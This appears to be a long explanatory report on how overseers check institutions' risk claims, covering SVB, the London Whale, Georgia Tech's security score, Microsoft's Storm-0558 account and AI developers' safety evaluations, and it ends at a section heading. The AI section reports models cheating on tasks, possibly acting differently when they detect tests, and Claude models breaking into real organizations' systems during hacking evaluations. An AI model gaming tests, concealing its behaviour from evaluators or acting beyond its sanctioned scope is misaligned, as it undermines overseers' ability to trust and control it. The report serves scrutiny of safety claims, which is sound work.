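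The bank treated its cash needs similarly. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress in its own test. It repeatedly failed, falling about $18 billion short at the end of August. In October management revised the test's assumptions about undrawn loans and payments within the day, which lowered the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Those revisions would have cut the August shortfall to about $5 billion without adding any cash. The Federal Reserve could not establish why management made them, but senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

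### The missing figure in the annual report

According to Bloomberg Law, SVB had reported both measures to investors for ten years but left EVE out of its last annual report without explanation. The report was dated 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank collapsed.

US rules required a bank to disclose only one of the two measures, so SVB was allowed to leave out its EVE figure. Its representatives did not respond to Bloomberg Law, and its auditor, KPMG, stood by its audits but would not discuss a client. Many other banks published no EVE figure either. The Risk.net article *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* covered American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, apart from the largest global ones. Eleven disclosed EVE results at the end of March 2023, another 11 mentioned EVE limits without giving figures, and three didn't mention EVE.

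A careful reader could still have learned something from the omission, because a company that drops a measure after a decade has usually done so deliberately. They could also have found the roughly $15 billion loss on the held-to-maturity securities elsewhere in SVB's accounts.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

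### What the supervisors saw

Federal Reserve staff had noticed nearly all of this. The dates below come from the two reviews, including *Additional Topics*, the Federal Reserve's chapter on what its analysts knew.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | EVE outside its limits, and too little testing of assumptions | Gave advice and verbal comments, but no formal finding |
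| Late 2021 | The EVE breach again, in an internal surveillance report | No clear effect on supervision |
| January to April 2022 | SVB's plan to lengthen deposit duration, then its own list of gaps in its risk measurement | Recorded no concerns |
| June 2022 | SVB among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital | Put the parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Weak management and risk controls | Lowered the management rating, but left market risk at "satisfactory" |
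| November 2022 | Interest income falling when SVB's model had predicted a rise | Issued a formal finding and planned a lower market-risk rating for early 2023 |
| February 2023 | Unrealized losses equal to 110 percent of capital | Briefed the central bank's governors, for information |

The November finding came closest to identifying the problem. Examiners wrote to SVB that its simulations had given it "a false sense of safety" as rates rose. They had compared the bank's forecast of net interest income with what happened, which is one of the best tests of any model. But Risk.net reports that they didn't explicitly direct SVB's attention to economic value of equity (EVE) in the letter.

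### Why they did not act in time

Two teams supervised SVB in turn, and according to the Federal Reserve OIG they made opposite mistakes. The team for regional banks, which supervised SVB until 2021, noticed weak risk management but still rated the managers satisfactory because the bank's financial results were good. The team for large banks then took over and concentrated on risk management, paying too little attention to the bank's finances as its losses grew. Neither approach showed whether SVB could survive higher rates, though each seemed reasonable to the examiners using it.

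Staffing was part of the problem. One examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and the securities portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and models as well. A planning tool designed for small banks recommended 50 hours a year for SVB's liquidity in 2019 and 2020. One interviewee called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". But total supervision time rose from 7,919 hours in 2019 to 24,719 in 2022, and the larger team still did no full review of interest-rate risk. It postponed one until 2023 because it had found serious problems in governance and liquidity and wanted to deal with those first.

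Supervisors focused on areas with poor ratings, so SVB's satisfactory rating for market risk discouraged a closer look. The rating had been satisfactory for years, partly because nobody had examined market risk in depth. When the large-bank team wanted to lower other ratings in late 2021, it decided it needed more evidence to overturn ratings issued only months earlier. In its own review, the Federal Reserve also blamed both a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size and the less assertive supervision that followed.

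The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. On 1 March 2023, 23 of the 24 stock analysts covering SVB's parent recommended buying or holding its shares. But SVB had told its supervisors about the change in deposit duration before making it, which gave them an advantage over the analysts.

### Criticizing procedures instead of the balance sheet

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Paul Kupiec, an economist who had worked at both the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, argued in his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Supervisory lessons from the SVB Failure* (2023), that most of them were about the wrong thing. He said that virtually all the findings concerned models, procedures and internal limits. He gave the example of a November 2021 letter on liquidity that required SVB to update a project plan and assign enough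 staff to it.

The supervisors had, in effect, asked whether SVB had a sound process for managing risk, which is an easier question than whether it could withstand higher rates. They made this substitution themselves, as US securities regulators did in their inquiries into Bernard Madoff's fraud. It assumes that a bank with good procedures will notice a dangerous balance sheet and correct it in time. This may be true over several years, but SVB had only months to make the correction.

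To show that the danger was visible, Kupiec used the financial reports that every US bank files each quarter, which become public about six weeks later. The unrealized loss on SVB's held-to-maturity securities was $1 billion at the end of 2021. It reached $7 billion in March 2022, $11.2 billion in June and almost $16 billion in September, then ended the year at $15.2 billion. Subtracting the December loss from SVB's core capital of nearly $17 billion leaves less than $2 billion, before counting losses on long-term loans. Kupiec therefore concluded that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices.

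His calculation needs no model of depositors, but it values the assets at market prices and the deposits at the full amount owed, which is the same as assuming that deposits have zero duration. A defender of SVB could fairly reply that loyal, low-cost deposits are worth something to a bank, and that many banks live through periods of large unrealized losses. That is true as long as the depositors stay, but SVB's left within two days in March 2023, so zero turned out to be the right assumption.

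Kupiec went too far in saying that no supervisory letter addressed the risk in SVB's funding. The November 2021 findings noted that recent deposits were mostly uninsured and criticized the bank for basing its deposit assumptions on banks that weren't comparable. But the examiners asked SVB for better modelling, when they could have asked for more capital or shorter-term securities. Another witness at the hearing wanted closer monitoring of banks' interest-rate models (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). The two proposals are compatible, since an examiner can use the public figures to decide which models need checking.

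### The London Whale

A bank can lower a risk figure as easily by changing its model as by changing an assumption. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trader responsible became known as the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. His office, the chief investment office, measured risk with value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days.

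The bank changed its value-at-risk model during the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. A risk committee approved the new model, which understated the risk. The magazine CFO, summarizing the bank's investigation, reports that staff ran the model on spreadsheets that an internal group called "error prone".

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) explains how one formula in those spreadsheets lowered the result. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate went from 2 to 3 percent, the correct answer was 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement and made the market look less volatile than it was.

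*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that in February 2012 another of JPMorgan's risk measures had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion on the trades, and that a senior risk manager had dismissed this as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The subcommittee drew on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents. One accurate projection doesn't prove that the measure was generally reliable, but when two measures of the same portfolio disagree so widely, an overseer should ask the bank to explain the gap before accepting the lower figure.

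The formula error looks like an accident, whereas SVB chose its new assumption. A supervisor could have challenged both figures without establishing anyone's motives, because in each case something other than a safer portfolio had lowered the reported risk.

### Recalculating the figure

When a bank changes a model or an assumption, its supervisor can ask for the risk figure under both the old and new versions, calculated on the same balance sheet. In an invented example, a bank assumes a longer duration for its deposits and drops its hedges, and its reported loss falls from 6.2 to 3.5. Under the old assumption, the loss on the new balance sheet would be 7.2, so the bank has become riskier by 1.0. The new assumption hides this by lowering the reported loss by 3.7.

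The supervisor also needs the date of each change and the reason for it. A change made just after a breach deserves more attention, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a breach is also a natural time to check whether a model is right. It also helps to ask for the bank's earlier changes. If every revision over five years has lowered the reported risk, the supervisor has grounds to doubt the next one.

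Calculating the loss for a range of deposit durations shows how much it depends on that assumption. With a loss limit of 4, the invented bank meets its limit only if deposit duration is at least 2.2 years, since (400 − 92 × 2.17) × 0.02 is about 4. The supervisor then only needs to ask whether the evidence rules out a duration below 2.2 years, not whether 3 years is exactly right. The evidence probably doesn't rule that out for a bank whose deposits have doubled in a year and whose customers all work in one industry.

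Someone independent of the bank should then rerun the calculation. Supervisors did this for SVB's liquidity in early 2023, though they could have done it just as easily a year earlier. The bank had assumed that many customers would wait until after the first 30 days of a crisis to withdraw their money. Moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days increased the projected outflow by as much as $27 billion, according to the Federal Reserve. The supervisors planned to recommend a formal finding, but SVB failed before they had finished.

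A supervisor can take this too far by always choosing the harshest assumption. At a deposit duration of zero, the hypothetical bank could meet its limit only by cutting its average asset duration from 4 years to 2, which would leave much less room for long-term fixed-rate loans. Supervisors would be wrong to ignore that most deposits at most banks stay for years. The harsh figure is more useful for planning, because the bank can use it to estimate how much it would need to borrow or raise if its depositors behaved as SVB's did.

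### Effective challenge and the 2026 guidance

Supervisors can't rerun every calculation, so they expect banks to have their own people question the models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this "effective challenge" and describes it as critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get the model changed.

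Both banks fell short of this. Some risk managers in JPMorgan's chief investment office did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. At SVB, the financial risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. SVB's internal auditors had been reporting problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the influence to get them fixed.

Both cases fell under guidance from April 2011, which the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced on 17 April 2026. The new version keeps several of the checks that would have helped at SVB. It recommends testing a model under alternative assumptions, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring whether it still works as customers and markets change. It also warns that a sound model can be risky if a bank uses it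 for the wrong purpose, a warning that applies to relying on next year's income to judge long-term losses.

The new guidance is narrower in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a group that would have included SVB. The 2011 definition of a model did not expressly exclude spreadsheet calculations, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions, but the 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A value-at-risk model would still count because it applies statistical theory, but a bank might treat a smaller calculation that feeds into it as outside the guidance, such as the single division where JPMorgan made its arithmetic error.

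The guidance is also not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that supervisors won't criticize a bank for non-compliance alone. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. A supervisor who finds an unsupported deposit assumption in 2026 therefore has to show why the assumption endangers the bank, and recalculating the loss is a direct way to do that.

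The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems.

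## Cybersecurity: tracing evidence to the system it describes

A supervisor who recalculates a bank's risk figure knows which bank it describes, but a cybersecurity overseer may not know which computer systems a security score describes. A large organization may run hundreds of separate systems, and a good score looks the same in a government database whether it describes all of them, one of them or none.

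In December 2020, the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) reported a score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus to the US Department of Defense. The Department of Justice later alleged in its *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) that no campus-wide system existed. The complaint, which is the source for this account, quotes internal messages and sworn testimony from university staff but gives only the government's side.

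### How the score works

Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts a set number for each requirement it has not met. It loses 5 points for a gap that could let attackers exploit the network or steal data on a significant scale, and 3 for a gap with a more limited effect.

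Three of the requirements cover the basic functions of antivirus software: protecting systems from malicious code (5 points), keeping that protection up to date (5) and scanning regularly (3). A laboratory that failed all three but met every other requirement would still score 97, so a high score does not rule out a serious weakness.

One requirement, that the contractor write a system security plan, carries no points. The plan sets out where the system begins and ends, what it connects to and how it meets each requirement. Without it, the assessor doesn't know what to assess, and the contractor can't calculate a score.

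Since late 2020, contractors have needed a recent score for each system relevant to a contract. The department said it could not visit about 220,000 contractors every three years, so most of them assess themselves. The department therefore relied on contractors to choose the right system as well as to score it honestly.

### What the laboratory lacked

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, which studies cybersecurity, began working for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2016. According to the complaint, the lab had no system security plan until February 2020. That plan left out most of the lab's desktops and laptops, which researchers used to connect to servers that held defense information. The lab's head of IT later called the omission a "scoping problem".

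He also testified that the lab did not generally install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021. He had believed that the university's firewall was checking for viruses, but that feature was switched off. Even with it on, the firewall would not have protected laptops while researchers used them on other networks. When a compliance officer suggested antivirus software in 2019, the lab's director called it "a nonstarter", and the university let the lab rely on other measures, such as the firewall.

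### A score for a model

Georgia Tech had hundreds of independent IT systems. The head of its compliance team testified that scoring the whole campus was "beyond impossible". His team instead wrote a plan for a model laboratory that used all the university's standard security tools, and scored that model, which he described as a "fictitious environment".

A model like this can help real labs write their own plans, but using its score for the campus required assuming that real labs followed it. The university's former security chief doubted that any lab had followed it completely. Under the department's scoring method, the lack of antivirus software alone would have limited Astrolavos's score to 97.

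The manager who oversaw government contracts testified that she had warned colleagues that officials could mistake the campus score for the university's overall score. The university submitted it anyway. In 2022, DARPA relied partly on that score when it signed another contract for work at the lab.

The database entry gave the scope as "enterprise" and the date of the security plan as 30 November 2020, three days before the university submitted the score. These details might have led an official to wonder how the university had assessed a whole campus so quickly, and to ask which machines the plan covered.

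### How two employees exposed the problem

Around the start of December 2021, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza of the university's cybersecurity team learned that the lab had no antivirus software and told the manager in charge of government contracts. She suspended billing on the contract, because charging the government during a known violation could count as a false claim. Within days, the lab's director dropped his opposition to the software and staff installed it.

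The complaint alleges that the university did not tell the department about the violation, return any money or correct the score. Craig and Koza sued in July 2022 under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers. The government can also take over the case, and here it took over some of the allegations.

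The Act allows triple damages and a further penalty for each false claim made knowingly. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. Other laws directly penalize misleading answers to regulators, but this Act covers claims for payment. The government therefore argued that the university's invoices were false because the lab had not met the security conditions of its contracts.

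Employees can detect this kind of substitution because they know which systems exist. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle a similar case brought by the former chief information officer of one of its laboratories. The lawyer who brought both cases reported having more than a dozen others under seal (kept secret by the courts for now), according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

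An employee who sues has a financial interest in the outcome, so an overseer needs to check the allegations against records. Lawsuits are also slow. Craig and Koza's internal report changed the lab's practice within days, but their lawsuit took more than three years to settle.

### The university's defense and the settlement

Georgia Tech denied the allegations. It generally argued that the contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the security rules. That argument matters because the disputed requirements depended on what information the lab held.

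There was some basis for the argument. The 2022 contract originally covered only fundamental research with no limits on publication, but the parties added restricted work a month later. For the earlier contract, the complaint cites messages in which lab staff discussed deleting controlled information from several servers. The director had also written that he could not share some slides without the government's permission. These messages are strong evidence that the lab held restricted information, though a court would still have had to decide what duties the lab had as a result.

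No court decided whether the allegations were true. The university's contracting affiliate agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000, half of it as restitution. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the affiliate "strictly denies" the allegations and admits no liability. The government agreed to pay Craig and Koza $201,250, or 23 percent of the total. The two contracts had brought in more than $30 million. The Justice Department did not explain how it arrived at the settlement amount, so the amount is a poor guide to the strength of the case.

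According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the newer Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program keeps the obligation to protect this information and strengthens the assessment requirements.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

Evidence can also lack a clear link to the event it is supposed to explain. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, along with the personal accounts of more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof that they had logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open business and government accounts too.

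Customers needed to know how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft couldn't be sure of protecting its next key until it knew how it had lost this one. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* gave an explanation centered on a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. The table compares this explanation with what was known by March 2024.

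| Step | What Microsoft wrote in September 2023 | Evidence by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A crash in April 2021 left the key in a crash dump. | It gave this as a finding. | It had found no crash dump containing the key. |
| The dump moved to a network connected to the internet. | It gave this as a finding. | Its rules had not prohibited such a move, so it could have happened. |
| The hackers took over an engineer's account with access to the dump. | It gave this as a finding. | Hackers had taken over an engineer's account in 2021, but nobody had found the dump. |
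| The hackers copied the key. | It had no logs of the theft but called this the "most probable mechanism". | It still had no direct evidence. |

Customers had asked how the key leaked, but the post described a way it could have leaked. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft, so a careful reader could tell that the last step was an inference. But readers could not tell from the post that the key's presence in the dump was also unproven.

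Many experts welcomed the post. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the world’s largest companies* quotes a former National Security Agency employee who called it "top notch". Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft had "discovered" how the hackers began their campaign. The security company Wiz praised Microsoft's openness in its *Storm-0558 Update* but said the post "raises as many questions as it answers".

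### Six months to a correction

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, was then investigating the break-in. It could not force a company to answer, but Microsoft cooperated fully. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the correction happened.

In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that it had realized soon after publishing the post that parts of it were inaccurate. It had not decided whether to update it. The Board followed up in writing several times. In one reply, Microsoft declined to describe its deliberations because they involved confidential legal advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future". It added a correction to the post on 12 March, four months after acknowledging the problem to the Board and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

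Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". In the correction, it noted that the new information didn't change its advice to customers or its count of those affected. Its leading theory was still that mistakes had let the key out of its secure environment and that the hackers had then reached it through an engineer's account. The Board thought the errors mattered, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

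When the Board finished, the company was still investigating 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. But it had failed by leaving customers with a firmer explanation than the evidence supported.

### What the logs could and could not show

The Board asked for logs, which are automatic records of what happened on a system and when, and established that Microsoft had none showing that the key was in a crash dump or had left the system in one. Microsoft explained in its post that it no longer had such logs because of its log retention rules. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep records of access to important keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards.

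Keeping logs for only a short time can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because companies typically kept logs for 30 days. An investigator who opens a 30-day log in mid-June can see back only to mid-May, so the log can't show whether the intrusion began before then.

The logs that survived were valuable. The State Department discovered the break-in because it paid for a premium service that recorded access to individual emails, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that hackers had entered its accounts on 21 June. Logs it provided later showed access on 6 June.

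Most victims had not bought the premium service, so Microsoft had never collected these records for them. For the same reason, British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

Investigators also need to know whether an attack would leave a trace in the log. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, tested this by imitating the hackers' method of taking emails. It concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in the premium log. Because of this finding, an organization with a complete log and no suspicious entries had good evidence that nobody had used this method on its accounts.

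### What happened to the Board

In response to the Board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025). Greene helped create the Board and later served on it, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Board was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies at the time and never finished the investigation. The executive order that created the Board remained in force, but the government had not appointed new members by November 2026.

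That month, outages struck Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other institutions within days. Officials tied none of them to hackers. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the affected institutions were largely investigating themselves, and that Microsoft had written its own account of what went wrong. With no Board, nobody had the job of asking follow-up questions like those that produced the 2024 correction.

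DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties in Congress have proposed a new review board for cybersecurity and AI. Greene recommends giving the existing Board a limited power to compel answers, with outside officials approving its use. He expects companies would cooperate more readily if they knew the power existed, so the Board would seldom need to use it.

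### What a certificate covers

Many organizations answer questions about security with a certificate or a completed checklist. An accurate certificate shows that an assessor checked certain controls on certain systems at a certain time, but an overseer usually wants to know whether an attacker would fail. To infer that from the certificate, the overseer has to assume that the assessment covered every system an attacker could use, that the controls work against real attacks, and that nothing important has changed since.

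A company can also meet every requirement on a checklist and still be easy to attack if the list is outdated or omits an important control. The Board found that the US government did not consistently require sound security practices from cloud companies. It recommended updating the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, and allowing special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

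Certificates are still useful, because basic controls stop many ordinary attacks and a common standard saves each customer from inspecting every supplier.

### Following the evidence to the machines

Suppose a regulator asks a payroll company whether hackers could steal its customers' bank details. The company sends a security certificate. The regulator can trace this evidence to the company's machines in four steps.

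Tracing the evidence starts with the scope statement, which defines what the assessor examined. The certificate covers "the payroll platform at the main data center" but not the offices where support staff open customer records.

Next, the regulator asks for the asset list, an inventory of the company's machines and software. The list contains 412 machines, but a scan of the network finds 431. Nobody can show that the 19 unlisted machines are protected, because the company did not know to check them. The comparison works only if the second count comes from a separate source. A scan can miss machines that are switched off or away from the office, so purchase records are a useful third source.

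The system security plan then shows how the machines connect. The regulator learns that support staff use their laptops to reach the payroll database, so the question covers those laptops even though they are outside the certificate's scope. At Georgia Tech, a similar check would have raised questions about the desktops and laptops that Astrolavos left out of its plan.

Finally, the regulator asks for raw logs instead of a summary. The company reports that it has installed antivirus software on all 412 listed machines, but the software's records show that only 380 have received an update in the past month. The other 32, together with the 19 unlisted machines, make 51 out of 431 (about 12 percent) without current protection, and a hacker may need only one of them to get in.

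### Testing with a real attack

Even perfect records can't show how well a firm's defenses would withstand a skilled attacker, so the Bank of England's CBEST program has professional testers attack banks and other financial firms with their permission. The regulator and the firm agree on which important services to test. Specialists study which criminals or governments might target the firm and how they work. Testers then imitate those methods on the firm's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the exercise. The firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they find, and the regulator follows its progress.

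Such a test comes much closer to answering the overseer's question than a checklist does. Testers can combine small weaknesses that look harmless on separate lines of a form, such as a reused password and a forgotten server. The test also shows whether the firm's staff notice the attack. In Microsoft's case, testers might have found that a consumer key opened business accounts, but only if someone had thought to give them such a key.

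Even when a test attack fails, the regulator has the answer to a narrower question than the one it asked. The failure shows only that one team, with limited time and rules against causing damage, did not get in, whereas a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for years. A firm can also get a better result by steering the testers away from its weakest systems, so the regulator has good reason to help set the scope.

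The tests are expensive, so regulators reserve them for important firms. They also publish summaries of common weaknesses so that other firms can look for them in their own systems. The summaries don't name the firms tested, because that could help attackers, so a bank's customers can't use them to judge that bank. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted more public detail about cloud companies. It recommended that CISA check every year which security practices the major providers to the US government were using, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer.

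## Artificial intelligence: comparing developers' safety claims with their evidence

AI developers run most of the tests behind their own safety claims and publish the results in documents called system cards, model cards or risk reports. Governments and the public want to know whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually answers the narrower question of how the model scored on particular tests under particular conditions.

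To get from a score to a claim about harm, a developer needs four linking assumptions:

- The test resembles the harm. For instance, a model that does badly on a biology exam must also be of little use in a laboratory.
- The developer tested the model at full strength, so outsiders with better tools or more patience could not get much more out of it.
- The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.
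- Some stated score would have changed the decision. If the developer would have called the model safe whatever the result, the claim does not rest on the test.

### Scores without a limit

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) mainly challenges the last assumption, as it appears in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the other test was becoming too easy to be informative. These results look more like evidence of danger than of safety. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 could not yet give novices this help, or what result would have shown that it could.

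Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with people's scores. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was less capable than an expert or would be safe even if it were more capable. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. In its report on an earlier model, Anthropic had also said that one biology test was too easy to rule out danger, but it did not repeat that warning for the Claude 4 models.

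The cybersecurity claims had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models could not do well enough in professional-level hacking exercises, yet one of its systems had solved 70 percent of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but the earlier model had already passed two of the three, and Anthropic gave no figure for Opus 4.

Stein-Perlman accepted that DeepMind's low cybersecurity scores suggested safety, and that companies might have good reasons for some of their unexplained choices. But Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders could not check those reasons, even though companies should find it easy to write down how to interpret a result and what would change their minds.

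### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which develops the Grok models, did state a limit. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company made it a condition of release that a model's dishonesty rate stay below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. This was its only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

MASK compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. For example, a model might say, when asked neutrally, that a certain pill causes headaches. If it then denies this when told to act as the manufacturer's press officer, it has lied. A model that wrongly believes the pill is harmless and says so both times is mistaken but honest. The benchmark therefore measures honesty separately from knowledge, which an ordinary quiz can't do.

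A model that lied in 49 percent of these tests would have met xAI's limit, and the company did not explain why it set the limit at 50 percent. A bigger problem is that MASK scores may be a poor measure of loss-of-control risk. In the press-officer example, the model lies because a person has pushed it to. An obedient model could therefore score badly, while a model that deceived its developers for its own aims might have no reason to lie in such a test. xAI also wrote that many loss-of-control scenarios depend on abilities such as hacking, which it tracked separately and which MASK does not measure.

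Later that month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK. xAI said it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The implied objection, that the test did not suit the product, may be partly right, since programmers seldom ask a coding tool to play roles such as press officer. But xAI's criterion made no exception for coding models, and honesty also matters in a program that changes files and then reports what it has done.

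xAI gave other evidence. It monitored how Grok answered the public on the social network X, and it concluded that its models did not show high levels of worrying tendencies in real use. It published no figures for this conclusion in the framework.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the MASK criterion in the same words. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, dropped it. The new section on loss of control refers to unnamed benchmarks, simulated deployments and monitoring after release, and the final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence. This allows xAI to weigh better evidence than a single honesty score, but outsiders can no longer use a published result to show a breach of the company's rule, as they could with the 71.9 percent result.

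### Testing at full strength

A low score may reflect how a developer ran the test. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, such as giving it suitable tools, fixing the format of its answers and stopping it from giving up early. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it will be when a determined user runs it.

Stein-Perlman deliberately collected bad examples. In one, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Sonnet on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, and the older scored 0.21 and the newer 0.24. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had measured 0.51 for the older version. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for that version was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but did not explain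 why.

In another case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman still believed Meta was right that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's testing could not support that conclusion.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each task in a test every time it tries. It scores about 10 percent with one attempt per task, and about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10) if the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success. Google DeepMind first reported a score of roughly 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72.

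Which figure is more useful depends on the harm. A hacker can try a break-in ten times and know at once which try worked, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger. Someone following ten sets of laboratory instructions might need weeks to test each one and might never learn which was correct.

An outside evaluator can ask a developer about such details. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's recorded reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist's value still depends on the accuracy of answers from the company under examination.

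### Behaving the same outside the test

An AI model, unlike a child seat in a crash test, may be able to recognize that it is being tested. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a model might then change its behavior, intentionally or not. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will produce more good results without showing how it behaves the rest of the time.

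In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking evaluations in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems.

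*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as a sign of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this explanation. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on once they were dealing with real systems, or whether they had noticed that the systems were real. The company has a partial defense, because its testers had told the models that nothing was real. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

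When Anthropic first counted the incidents, it also assumed that it knew of all the relevant transcripts. It searched about 141,000 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and announced three incidents in July 2026. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

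### Biological risk: exam scores and laboratory work

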